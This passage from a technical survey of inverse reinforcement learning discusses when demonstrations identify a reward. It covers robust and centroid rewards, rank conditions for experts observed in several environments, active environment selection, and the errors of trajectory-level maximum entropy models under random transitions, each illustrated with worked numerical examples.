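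A state-only reward could express such preferences if designers included the last action in the state. But the agent's position and last action often determine its previous position, so a reward on the new state can again contain a shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), that depends on the old dynamics.

*Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) points out that learning the state-only version requires the actual next state, which is often missing when the learner has only recorded data or sees only part of the environment. Its experiments therefore use AIRL's state-action form, to which the argument for transfer doesn't apply.

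### Knowing the reward of one action

Economists have long studied people's choices with dynamic discrete choice models, in which each option has a random extra payoff that only the chooser sees. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that, with a standard distribution for these payoffs, choosers in the model behave the same way as an entropy-regularised expert. The note also covers Magnac and Thesmar's assumption that the learner knows the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. This assumption allows rewards to depend on actions.

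This helps because the anchor fixes the free level of each state. Suppose the agent can always choose to stop, which ends the episode with a reward of 0. With τ = 1, the formula for feasible rewards gives 0 = log π(stop | s) + V(s), so the value of a state is −log π(stop | s). In the earlier one-step example, the other two actions had rewards of 1 and 0 in state A and 11 and 10 in state B. An expert would stop 21% of the time in A but about once in 82,000 visits in B. From these frequencies, the learner could infer state values of 1.6 and 11.3 and then recover every reward.

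Estimating such a small probability would take a great many visits to B. The known reward also has to be right. If an agent actually lost 3 points by stopping in B, every learned reward there would be 3 points too high, and an agent that could choose between A and B would overvalue B.

### Planning for the worst reward that fits

If no such assumption is safe, a learner can accept the ambiguity and choose a policy that does reasonably well under all the rewards that fit. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, choose the decision x that solves

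min over x of max over r in the feasible set of L(r, x)

where L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. When the decision is a policy for a new environment, L is its suboptimality there. The value of this minimum, which they call the "uninformativeness" of the data, is a guarantee. If the feasible set contains the true reward, the chosen policy can't lose more than this.

For the delivery robot, suppose the learner knows everything except the value of a fall, which lies between −50 and 0. Demonstrations on the dry floor don't narrow this range. On the wet floor, if a fall is worth −50, taking the stairs loses 4.19 compared with the corridor. If a fall is worth 0, taking the corridor loses 0.81 compared with the stairs. The robust policy takes the stairs with probability 0.16, which makes the expected loss 0.68 in both extreme cases. If the learner instead believed that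 a fall could be no worse than −5, the stairs would be the better route under every possible reward, and the robot would always take them. The guarantee therefore depends on limits that someone must choose without help from the demonstrations.

When the required output is a reward, the robust choice may lie outside the feasible set, which contains the rewards that explain the expert's behaviour. Most IRL algorithms instead return an arbitrary reward from this set.

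Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one policy is than another under the unknown true reward, which is a narrower task than planning. The data can include demonstrations, possibly from several environments, and comparisons of trajectories or policies. Rob-ReL finds the largest difference M and the smallest difference m between the two policies' performance that any feasible reward allows. Its estimate is the midpoint (M + m)/2, so its error is at most (M − m)/2.

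They prove that the number of samples and the computing time grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof requires that some reward satisfy all the constraints by some margin, so the learner can't assume the expert is exactly optimal and must allow for at least a small shortfall from optimal performance.

In a small example, an agent drives along a three-lane road past a ball, a square and a triangle, which a simulated person values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The policy that always steers right is worth 0.39 more to this person than the one that always steers left. Given six pieces of feedback, Rob-ReL found that the difference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. It returned 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82, whereas an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by 1.64. The range includes zero, which shows that the feedback didn't settle which policy the person preferred.

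Rob-ReL does not solve the planning problem for new dynamics. In their paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli note that this problem is generally computationally hard, and that a policy built for the worst case may be too cautious.

### Averaging over the rewards that fit

The centroid paper minimises the average loss instead of the largest one. This is much easier because a policy's value is linear in the reward, so the policy with the lowest average loss is the one that is optimal for the average reward. If every reward for a fall between −50 and 0 counts equally, the average is −25. The wet stairs are then worth 8.1 − 2.5 = 5.6, and the robot takes the corridor.

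The feasible set is unbounded, so an average over it needs limits, and these are difficult to choose. A common choice is to give equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1, but Lazzati and Metelli prove that this favours some expert policies over others before the learner has seen any data. They instead limit the optimal values and advantages, which gives every policy the same weight in the original environment but may not do so in the new one.

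With these limits, the average reward, or centroid, has a simple formula. For an entropy-regularised expert, every feasible reward is τ log π(a | s) plus a shaping term built from a value function v. The limits treat positive and negative values of v alike, so the shaping terms average to zero. After rescaling, the centroid is

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

For an optimal expert, it is 1 for the action the expert takes in each visited state and 0 for the others.

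The learner can estimate these rewards from demonstrations alone, without knowing the dynamics. If the expert is optimal, the learner only needs to see every state the expert visits. If there are 20 such states and each appears in at least 5% of trajectories, 120 trajectories are enough to see them all with 95% confidence. In the original environment, a policy that is optimal for the exact centroid is also optimal for the expert's true reward if the model of the expert is right.

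The reward log π(a | s) is the same entangled reward that Fu and colleagues rejected because it fails in new environments. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge this, but defend it as having the smallest average error for a learner that assumes nothing more. A learner that knows the true reward depends only on the state can do better, because it can exclude most of the rewards being averaged over.

On the wet floor, the centroid computed from an optimal expert's dry-floor demonstrations makes the robot take the short route. The centroid assigns a reward of 1 to each of the expert's two moves. If there are two actions, the estimator assigns 1/2 to each move in the corridor, which the expert never visited. The short route then scores 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81, and the corridor scores 1.22. Averaging over the value of a fall gave the opposite answer because that calculation used the information that falls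 might be bad.

Lazzati and Metelli also simulated a 10 × 10 grid in which the controls were reversed in the new environment, so pressing "right" moved the agent left. The expert had walked a few steps to the right and stopped. In the new environment, the agent tried to repeat the expert's button presses in the states the expert had visited. That is reasonable if the presses themselves mattered, but if the expert was walking towards a particular place, the same presses take the agent away from it.

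## In how many environments must the expert be observed?

Watching the same expert use the reversed controls would show whether the expert cared about the button presses or the destination. An expert who cared about the destination would switch to pressing "left", while one who cared about the presses would keep pressing "right" and move left. A second environment can therefore provide information that even unlimited data from the first cannot. In theory two environments are often enough, but with realistic amounts of data the choice of environments matters a great deal.

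### What two environments leave open

If a reward on states and actions fits an entropy-regularised expert in one environment, it equals the true reward plus a shaping term v(s) − γE[v(s′)], where the expectation is taken under that environment's dynamics. Each environment's shaping terms form a subspace, so if a reward fits the expert in two environments, its difference from the true reward must lie in both subspaces. Both always contain the constants. If they share nothing else, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant, which is enough for transfer to any new dynamics.

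Counting parameters suggests that two environments should usually be enough. With 20 states and 5 actions, the expert's policy in one environment leaves 20 free parameters in the reward, and its policy in a second environment adds another 80 constraints.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao and colleagues proved that two environments suffice if they are "value-distinguishing", meaning that no shaping term built from a non-constant v in one environment equals a term built from a non-constant function in the other. They did not say how to check this. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found an equivalent condition that a computer can verify, and proved that it is necessary as well as sufficient:

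rank[E − γP₀, E − γP₁] = 2|S| − 1

Here |S| is the number of states. P₀ and P₁ are the transition matrices, with one row for each state-action pair and one column for each next state. E is a matrix of the same shape that copies each state's value to all its actions. The columns of E − γP₀ span the first shaping subspace and those of E − γP₁ span the second. Each subspace has |S| dimensions, so a combined rank of 2|S| − 1 means the two subspaces share exactly one dimension, the constants. If the discount factors differ, each block uses its own γ.

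The robot that moves between two rooms by pressing buttons passes this test if the second environment swaps the buttons, so that the left button leads to the room on the right. Let γ = 0.9, and let v be the function that defines a shaping term in the original environment and w the function that defines one in the swapped environment.

| | Original wiring | Swapped wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Left room, left button | 0.1 v_L | w_L − 0.9 w_R |
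| Left room, right button | v_L − 0.9 v_R | 0.1 w_L |
| Right room, left button | v_R − 0.9 v_L | 0.1 w_R |
| Right room, right button | 0.1 v_R | w_R − 0.9 w_L |

A change to the reward that neither expert's behaviour can reveal must make the two columns equal in every row. Subtracting the last row from the first gives 0.1(v_L − v_R) = 1.9(w_L − w_R), and subtracting the third from the second gives 1.9(v_L − v_R) = 0.1(w_L − w_R). The difference in v is therefore 19 times the difference in w by the first equation, but 1/19 of it by the second. Both differences must be zero, so the only changes that remain undetectable are constants. The matrix has rank 3, as the condition requires.

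Suppose the expert gets 1 point per step in the right room and τ = 1. In the original wiring, the expert presses the right button 71% of the time. A reward of 0.9 for pressing that button, wherever it leads, would explain this equally well. After the wiring is swapped, the expert presses the left button 71% of the time, which rules out the button reward.

### When another environment adds nothing

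An expert's behavior in two very different environments can be consistent with the same set of rewards. Suppose the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 in one environment and 0.25 in the other, whatever the expert does. Since its actions have no effect, the expert acts at random in both environments, and its behavior doesn't reveal which state it prefers.

A change in the discount factor alone can be enough. Rolland and colleagues show that two experts with the same dynamics and different discount factors identify the reward exactly when the differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked on top of each other, have rank |S| − 1. To see why, suppose that v and w give the same shaping term under discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. Subtracting the equations for two actions a and b gives

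(P_a − P_b)(γ₁v − γ₂w) = 0

If the rank condition holds, γ₁v − γ₂w must be constant. The original equation then implies that v − w is constant, and since γ₁ and γ₂ differ, v and w are each constant. The same rank condition determines whether one expert is enough to identify a state-only reward. The two rooms satisfy it because the buttons lead to different places. The learner must know each expert's discount factor.

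Three environments can be enough even when no two of them are, because the three subspaces may share only the constants even if each pair shares more. Rolland and colleagues extend their test to this case by adding the third environment's equations and requiring a rank of 3|S| − 1.

However, they also prove that some rewards stay ambiguous no matter how many experts the learner observes. This happens whenever part of the state changes independently of the agent and the rest of the state, as the weather or a stock market index might. Giving the delivery robot 5 extra points on every rainy day would not change its behavior in any building. Any function of the weather can be written as a shaping term, whatever the weather's transition probabilities are, so it belongs to every environment's subspace.

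This ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent can't influence the weather in the new environment either. It would matter for a robot that could choose between a rainy city and a dry one. Rolland and colleagues also study when a reward that fits two experts gives the optimal policy in a third environment, even if the reward remains ambiguous. For this to hold, any change to the reward that is a shaping term in both source environments must also be one in the third.

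Restricting the reward can help too. If it is a weighted sum of d known features, the learner has only d weights to find. Rolland and colleagues give a rank condition for this case that is easier to satisfy with fewer features. If no weighted sum of the features is a nonzero constant, the learner may recover the reward exactly, rather than only up to an additive constant.

### An example where the rank is right and the reward is wrong

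These conditions assume that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. Cao and colleagues warned that when the policies and dynamics are estimated, the stability of the result depends on how well conditioned the equations are. They suggest comparing the system's largest singular value with its second smallest, because the constants always make the smallest zero.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2024 how badly inverse reinforcement learning can fail with finite data. Their example has two states, 0 and 1, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and τ = 1. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it by a small amount β.

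Suppose the learner gets the sign wrong and infers a reward of −1 in state 1. This fits the first expert perfectly, because actions don't matter in that expert's environment. It also nearly fits the second. With β = 0.01, an expert who wants to be in state 1 takes action 0 in state 0 about 49.8% of the time, and one who wants to avoid state 1 takes it about 50.2%. The rank condition holds for every β above zero, so exact policies would identify the reward. But a learner would need to see about 130,000 choices in state 0 to tell with 95% confidence whether the expert wants to be in state 1 or to avoid it.

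In a third environment, the agent can never leave state 1, and in state 0 it can choose to stay or to move to state 1. An agent with the true reward leaves state 0 with probability 0.79 at each step. An agent with the reversed reward stays there with probability 0.96. If both states are equally likely at the start, the reversed reward loses about 4.81 out of a possible 16.2, including the entropy bonus. (The paper's printed formula for this environment puts the choice in state 1 instead. That version would give a loss of only about 1.1, whereas the one described here reproduces the reported 4.81.)

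### How different must the environments be?

Instead of asking only whether the two subspaces share anything besides the constants, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the angle between them. The first principal angle is always 0, but the second, θ₂, is above 0 exactly when the rank condition holds. If each expert is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, then the loss in any new environment is at most

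ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

The constants η and σ are the same as in their guarantee for transfer from a single environment to similar ones.

The proof can be pictured geometrically. If we ignore constants and consider only the two directions that matter most, perfect data from each expert confines the learned reward to a line through the true one. The lines cross only at the true reward. Estimation errors widen each line into a strip, and the strips overlap in a diamond. The closer the lines are to parallel, the longer the diamond. Its farthest corners are ε̄/sin(θ₂/2) from the true reward, where ε̄ is half the width of a strip.

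For the two rooms, swapping the buttons gives an angle of 84 degrees, so 1/sin²(θ₂/2) is about 2.2. If the second environment instead keeps the original wiring but its buttons fail 10% of the time, the factor is about 340. With a 1% failure rate, it is about 40,000. A reward transfers easily between similar environments, but for the same reason, observing the expert in the second one gives the learner little new information.

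For more than two experts, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour apply the bound to the pair with the largest second angle. They note that the resulting bound may be far too pessimistic because it ignores the other environments.

The learning algorithm searches for a reward under which all the experts are nearly optimal. In each round it trains a policy for the current reward in every environment and compares how often the policy and the expert take each action in each state. It then raises the reward for actions the expert takes more often and lowers it for actions the policy takes more often. With K environments, the number of demonstrations needed from each expert grows in proportion to K/ε̂². For two environments with 36 states and 4 actions, the constants in the proof give about 250,000 demonstrations per expert to reach ε̂ = 0.1 with 95% confidence, with value measured as a discounted average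 per step. The transfer bound then divides ε̂ by ησ, which can make the result very large.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory on a 6 × 6 grid where wind sometimes pushed the agent one cell further. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. They varied the probability of a push from 0.01 to 1, and gave the learner between 1,000 and 1 million demonstrations of 100 steps each. They then tested the learned reward in a south wind, and on a windless grid where each control moved the agent in a new direction.

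Stronger wind increased the second principal angle, brought the learned reward closer to the true one and reduced the loss in both test environments. The loss fell more on the grid with altered controls. When the wind was weak, the learned reward depended heavily on the algorithm's random starting values. More demonstrations helped, but even this small grid needed a great many, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

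### Choosing where to watch

Changing an environment often takes less effort than collecting a demonstration. A robotics lab can easily alter the weight or friction of an object, but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. In such cases, it makes sense to let the learner choose which environment the expert should act in next.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) studied this idea in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. According to Cao and colleagues, a learner that observes the expert in several suitably chosen environments can identify a state-only reward up to scale and a constant. The expert never errs, so the scale can't be known, and the learner sees the expert's whole policy in each environment. Amin and colleagues also considered the case where an adversary picks the tasks, and bounded the number of mistakes the learner can make.

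In the delivery robot example, the learner can make up for an expert who never errs by choosing the environments. Suppose the learner knows the whole reward except the value of a fall, which lies somewhere between −1,000 and 0, and can set how slippery the floor is. If the chance of slipping is 0.34%, the two routes are equally good when a fall is worth −500. An expert who takes the stairs at this setting must value a fall above −500, and one who takes the corridor must value it below −500. Each choice halves the range, so ten well-chosen floors narrow it to about 1 point. Ten observations on one floor would halve it only once, because the expert would make the same choice each time.

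In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) choose environments in which they expect the current reward estimate to perform worst. In their experiments, this gave more transferable rewards from fewer demonstrations than choosing environments at random, but they proved no guarantees. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the number of policies they must train in round k just to choose the next environment grows with k times the number of candidate environments.

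### How much would an environment reveal?

Villin and colleagues developed a selection rule with guarantees. They assume an entropy-regularised expert with a known temperature, a finite horizon and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The learner has a fixed set of environments, and the goal is to find a reward that works in all of them.

Their rule is based on how strongly a small change in the reward would alter the expert's behaviour, which determines how many demonstrations the learner needs to detect it. Villin and colleagues measure this sensitivity by the curvature of the optimal value as a function of the feature weights θ:

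H_P(θ) = ∇²V*_P(θ)

This matrix is the information that environment P provides. In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, any change to the reward adds up to a total along each trajectory. The information about that change is the variance of this total over the expert's trajectories, divided by τ.

On the dry floor with τ = 1, the expert takes the stairs with probability 0.847, so the information about an extra point for the short route is 0.847 × 0.153, or about 0.13. An extra point for both routes has no variance, so the demonstrations contain no information about it. With τ = 0.1, the expert almost never takes the corridor. The information about an extra point for the short route then drops to about 0.0000004, and the demonstrations reveal almost nothing about how much the two routes differ in reward.

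When transitions are random, luck also affects the totals, so the variance would overstate the information. In that case, Villin and colleagues use advantages, which compare each action with the expert's average behaviour in the same state and exclude that luck.

Information from successive demonstrations adds up. Let H_k be the sum after k rounds. The learner's uncertainty about the weights forms an ellipsoid that is narrow in directions with plenty of information and wide in the others. The information gain of an environment P is

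g_k(P) = max over v of (vᵀH_P v) / (vᵀH_k v)

where v ranges over all changes to the weights that some available environment can reveal. For example, an environment might add 10 units of information in a direction where the learner already has 50, and 1 unit in a direction where it has only 2. The ratios are 0.2 and 0.5, so the gain is 0.5 and comes from the direction with less information.

Villin and colleagues prove that, once the learner has enough data, its loss in P is at most a constant times g_k(P) times the squared radius of the ellipsoid. The learned reward could therefore do worst in the environment with the largest gain, which is also where a demonstration would help most.

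The curvature depends on the true reward, which the learner is still trying to find, so the algorithm has two phases. During a warm-up, it goes through the environments in turn (round-robin). Once the reward estimate is close enough to the truth, the algorithm uses it to calculate each environment's gain, requests demonstrations in the one with the largest gain, updates the estimate and repeats.

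After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the worst loss over the available environments is at most of order

d⋆ d_U / (nm)

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of dimensions of the reward that the environments can reveal between them, and d⋆ adjusts this number for the temperature and for random transitions. The bound requires the warm-up to take no more than half of the rounds, and m must not be too large. Ten times as many demonstrations cut it by a factor of about ten, whereas the bound of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour falls only by a factor of about three. Nor does the proof need their assumption that every policy visits every state.

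Adding environments to choose from lengthens the warm-up but doesn't otherwise worsen the bound. In the round-robin bound, the number of environments replaces d_U, since most of the demonstrations may come from environments that can provide no new information.

For a new environment outside the set, the bound has a second term that does not shrink with more data. This term measures how much the best policy in the new environment depends on parts of the reward that no environment in the set reveals. For example, if every floor in the set is dry, no choice among them will show how bad a fall is, so the bias on a wet floor will remain however many demonstrations are collected. Only adding a different kind of environment can fix this.

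### Random problems and mazes

The random problems mentioned earlier came in sets of ten deterministic training environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. Villin and colleagues used principal angles to control how much the environments in each set differed, and repeated every experiment 20 times. Calculating the right length for the warm-up requires knowing the true reward, so they used a third of the demonstrations for it instead. They also tried a version without a warm-up.

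When all ten environments revealed the same information, every method did about equally well, including those that copy the expert. As the environments became more diverse, methods that saw only one of them stopped improving. The table gives 100 times the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations. Unlike the training environments, the unseen ones had random transitions.

| Method | Evenly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
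|---|---|---|
| Active selection without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| RIME, one policy imitating experts in several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

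In the evenly diverse sets, almost all of the improvement came from observing the expert in several environments. Choosing among them added little, and the active rule selected them about equally often. In the uneven sets, the choice mattered much more. Round-robin barely outperformed behavioural cloning there, even though it learned a reward from all ten environments. The active rule mostly picked environments whose information was useful across the set, along with the one least like the others.

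The angles between pairs of environments would not have predicted these results. The evenly diverse sets produced much better rewards than the uneven ones, even though their second principal angle averaged less than 2 degrees, compared with about 33 degrees in the uneven sets. A likely reason is that ten environments together can rule out changes to the reward that no single pair can rule out. This supports Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's suspicion that their bound is loose for more than two experts.

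The second experiment used sets of 100 mazes on a 7 × 7 grid. The agent could move in four directions or wait, and it earned rewards for waiting in any of three goal cells. All the mazes in a set had the same goals and starting cell but different walls. Without a warm-up, active selection needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that round-robin reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60.

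In roughly a third of the mazes the active rule chose, walls blocked every goal. An expert that can't reach any goal has no reason to prefer one open cell to another, so it wanders at random. This shows that all the cells it can reach are equally good, and a single maze with few other walls can show this for much of the grid. In a maze with an open path, the expert goes to a goal and waits there, so a learner that saw only successful runs would learn much less about the other cells.

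The experiments support active selection more strongly than the theory does. The proof shows an advantage over round-robin only when there are more environments than dimensions to learn. The random problems had 10 environments and up to 100 dimensions, and the mazes had 100 environments and up to 245 dimensions. The guarantee also requires a warm-up, but active selection did better without one in the experiments. In the uneven sets of random problems, using a third of the demonstrations for a warm-up raised the loss on the training environments by about 15% compared with no warm-up, and using round-robin throughout roughly tripled it. Villin and colleagues suggest that the active rule may already begin with environments that reveal something new, which would make a separate warm-up unnecessary.

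Choosing all the environments in advance is less reliable. A version that did this, for cases where the expert is available only once, was still competitive on the random problems but did worse than round-robin in the mazes.

### One source and a known target

Sometimes the designer can observe the expert in only one environment but knows which environment the new agent will work in. Hao and colleagues address this case with a method they call a coupled minimax approach. According to Villin and colleagues, the method has guarantees for finite data if the demonstrations cover the states and actions that matter in the target environment.

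A learner that knows the target environment has to find less of the reward, since errors that don't affect behaviour there are harmless. But good coverage alone can't resolve the ambiguity, as the example of the swapped destinations showed. So to guarantee a small loss under the expert's true reward, a method that uses a single source needs either more information about the reward or a target similar enough to the source.

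### The same expert, with the same reward

The evidence for learning from several environments comes from small problems in which researchers could list every state and compute policies almost exactly. The experts were simulated and followed the assumed softmax model. Villin and colleagues gave each state-action pair its own feature, so assuming a linear reward did not exclude any reward function. In a larger problem, someone has to choose the features, and the method cannot recover a reward that depends on anything else. Villin and colleagues propose using the last hidden layer of a neural network as features, but leave this for future work. Their method also needs a separate policy for every environment, which takes a lot of computation when there are many.

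All these methods also assume that the expert pursues the same reward everywhere. A person who drives boldly on an empty test track may care more about safety in a city, and demonstrations in different environments may come from different people. Combining such data as if it reflected a single reward could produce a compromise that matches none of the experts' actual rewards.

Comparing two experts' policies partly tests whether they have the same reward. The comparison gives one equation for each state-action pair, usually more equations than unknowns. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 equations, and choosing the unknown values can account for at most 39 of them, so the policies must meet at least 61 independent conditions if both experts have the same reward. Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for these conditions to fail, since it concludes that a reward consistent with both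 policies is either unique up to a constant or doesn't exist. With estimated policies, small violations will occur by chance. Even a large violation doesn't show whether the experts have different rewards or the learner has the wrong model of how they choose.

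## What goes wrong when transitions are random?

A common mistake in modelling an expert is to treat chance outcomes as the expert's choices. It goes back to *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), which models an expert's whole trajectory as a single random draw. In a deterministic environment, the probability of each trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its return. Of all the distributions that match the expert's average feature totals, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds no further preference between trajectories.

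The trajectory model works well when outcomes are certain. Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, treating the road network as deterministic. On new trips, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3% for a softmax over ordinary optimal values. The two models differ in how they handle branching routes. If two of three equally good routes begin with the same turn, the trajectory model gives each route a third of the probability, while the softmax gives 25% to each of the two that share a turn and 50% to the third.

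For random environments, they multiplied each trajectory's weight by the probability of its transitions:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(return/τ) × Π P(s′ | s, a)

They presented this as an approximation that is valid if randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also restricts the plain exponential form to deterministic environments and adds the dynamics when outcomes are random.

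### A gamble that nearly always wins

Suppose an expert can take 6 points for certain or accept a gamble that pays 10 or 0 with equal probability. With τ = 1, the safe trajectory has a weight of e⁶, or about 403. The winning gamble has a weight of 0.5 × e¹⁰, or about 11,013, and the losing one has a weight of 0.5 × e⁰, or 0.5. Dividing each weight by the total gives probabilities of 3.5% for the safe trajectory, 96.5% for the winning gamble and 0.004% for the losing one.

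According to this model, the expert gambles 96% of the time and almost never loses. In reality, half of all gambles lose, and a gamble is worth only 5 on average. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains the error by moving the transition probabilities inside the exponential, where they become a "log cost" subtracted from the return. In effect, the model lets the expert guarantee a win by giving up log 2, or 0.69 points.

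The same error appears in the values that guide each choice. Let Z(s, a) be the total weight of everything that can follow action a in state s, and let Z(s) be the sum of Z(s, a) over all actions. Without discounting,

Z(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/τ) Σ P(s′ | s, a) Z(s′)

Writing Q(s, a) = τ log Z(s, a) and V(s) = τ log Z(s) turns this into

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + τ log E[exp(V(s′)/τ)]

The expert then chooses by a softmax over these Q-values. The second term, a log-average-exponential, averages the exponentials of the possible next values and takes the logarithm, so high values dominate. For the gamble it gives log(0.5e¹⁰ + 0.5) = 9.31 instead of the average, 5. When the possible values are close together, the term exceeds their average by roughly their variance divided by 2τ. As the temperature falls, it approaches the highest possible value, so an expert who almost never errs would plan as if the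 best outcome were certain.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives this formula by assuming that the agent acted optimally and inferring what probably happened. That assumption changes the inferred dynamics as well as the inferred actions. For example, if we know that someone gambled and things went well, we infer that the gamble probably won. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the resulting optimism an artifact of exact inference.

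The delivery robot example shows how little a possible fall on the wet floor affects this model's predictions. The trajectory model scores the stairs at log(0.9e⁹ + 0.1e⁻⁵⁰) = 8.89, above the corridor's 7.29, and predicts that the expert takes them 83% of the time. An entropy-regularised expert who averages over outcomes would take them only 1.5% of the time. Increasing the penalty for falling barely changes the model's prediction, because e⁻⁵⁰ is already practically zero. If the learner knows the other rewards, no penalty for falling can therefore explain an expert who avoids the stairs.

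### Leaving luck out of the choice

The exact formula that Ziebart and colleagues started from also has a problem. It fixes in advance what each action would lead to, applies the deterministic model, and then averages over the possible outcomes. This describes an expert who already knows how the gamble will turn out. Such an expert takes a winning gamble 98% of the time and a losing one 0.2% of the time, which averages to 49%. To simplify the formula, they assumed that the total weight of all trajectories is the same whatever the outcomes are, but in this example the total is 55 times as large when the gamble would win.

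Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, started instead from the fact that future states cannot influence earlier actions. They maximised the causal entropy, which is the sum of the entropies of the actions, each given only what the expert has seen by then. The solution keeps the softmax over actions but replaces the log-average-exponential with an ordinary average:

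Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

Most of the theory in the previous sections assumes this entropy-regularised expert. The gamble is now worth 5, so the expert takes the safe option with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also proved that the causal model has the smallest worst-case prediction error, measured by log loss, among models that are given the dynamics and the expert's feature totals and receive each state only as it occurs. Levine derives the same formula by holding the dynamics fixed and letting only the policy vary.

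When each action has only one possible outcome, the log-average-exponential equals the average. The two models therefore agree in deterministic environments, and the taxi data could not have distinguished them.

### The reward that the wrong model infers

Suppose the expert follows the causal model and takes the safe option 73% of the time. The learner uses the trajectory model and already knows that the safe option is worth 6 and a loss is worth 0. To match the expert, it needs a value x for winning that makes the gamble worth 5:

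log(0.5eˣ + 0.5) = 5

The solution is x = 5.7 instead of 10. The trajectory model makes gambling look more attractive than it is, so the learner lowers the prize to fit the expert's caution. The algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues gives the same answer. It uses the trajectory model for the action probabilities but the true dynamics to calculate how often each state occurs, so matching the expert's feature totals means matching the expert's choices.

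Nothing seems wrong in the original environment. The learned reward and the trajectory model together reproduce the expert's 73%, and an agent that maximises the average learned reward correctly plays safe.

If the chance of winning rises to 0.9, the gamble is truly worth 9, and the expert would take it 95% of the time. Under the learned reward it is worth only 0.9 × 5.7 = 5.1, so the new agent still takes the 6 and earns 3 points less on average than it would by gambling. It would even turn down a gamble that was certain to win, because 5.7 is less than 6. Planning with the trajectory model in the new environment doesn't fix this, since the gamble is worth only 5.6 under that model.

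### Shaping with one sampled next state

Gleave and Toyer point out a related problem with adversarial IRL, which uses a discriminator to tell the expert's moves from the policy's. Many of its key results hold only in deterministic environments. The learned function f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) should end up equal to log π(a | s), which doesn't depend on the next state s′.

Suppose the agent in the gamble receives its points in the state it reaches after choosing, and training has found the correct potentials: 10 after a win, 0 after a loss and 6.31 at the start. Without discounting, f for the gamble is 10 − 6.31 = 3.69 after a win and −6.31 after a loss. The average is −1.31, the logarithm of 0.27, as it should be, but each sample is off by 5.

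The discriminator then assigns a 99.3% probability that a winning gamble came from the expert, and the same probability that a losing one came from the policy, even if the expert and policy behave identically. The policy's training reward for gambling is +5 after a win and −5 after a loss, although the two options differ in value by only 1.

More data would average out the noise in the policy's training, but it would make the learned reward worse. The discriminator's training penalises confident mistakes, so if the policy matches the expert, the discriminator's best output is 1/2 for every move. It can only output 1/2 every time if the potentials after a win and after a loss are equal. In this example each of those states has only one action, so the learned reward there equals the potential. If the safe option is worth 6, the learned rewards for winning and losing are both 5. These rewards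 fit the expert's behaviour perfectly at even odds, but at a 90% chance of winning the agent again wrongly plays safe.

### Averaging over a learned transition model

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, replace the sampled next state with an average:

f(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[φ(s′)] − φ(s)

Here R is the learned reward and φ is the learned potential. The algorithm computes the average using a transition model that it trains alongside them. This model is an ensemble of seven neural networks that predict a distribution over next states. The algorithm also uses it to simulate four-step runs as extra training data for the policy.

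With an accurate transition model, the average potential after the gamble is 5 whether the agent won or lost, so f can equal log π(a | s) on every sample. The true potentials of 10 and 0 now fit, but so do 5 and 5. Averaging removes the conflict but does not determine how good each outcome is. R also depends on the action, so the argument that a state-only reward transfers does not apply to R.

The averaged shaping term depends on the dynamics, so a designer who keeps it in a new environment has to recompute it there. Otherwise, the error from the swapped destinations returns.

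Zhan and colleagues bound the damage from an inaccurate transition model. Let ε be the model's error in total variation distance, the largest amount by which it can misjudge the probability of any set of next states. With |S| states and rewards of at most R_max, every feasible reward under the true dynamics has a counterpart under the learned dynamics that differs from it by at most

γ|S| ε R_max / (1 − γ)

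The second bound limits the difference between the best policy's value under the true reward and dynamics and the best policy's value under the learned ones:

ε R_max [γ + (1 + γ)|S|] / (1 − γ)²

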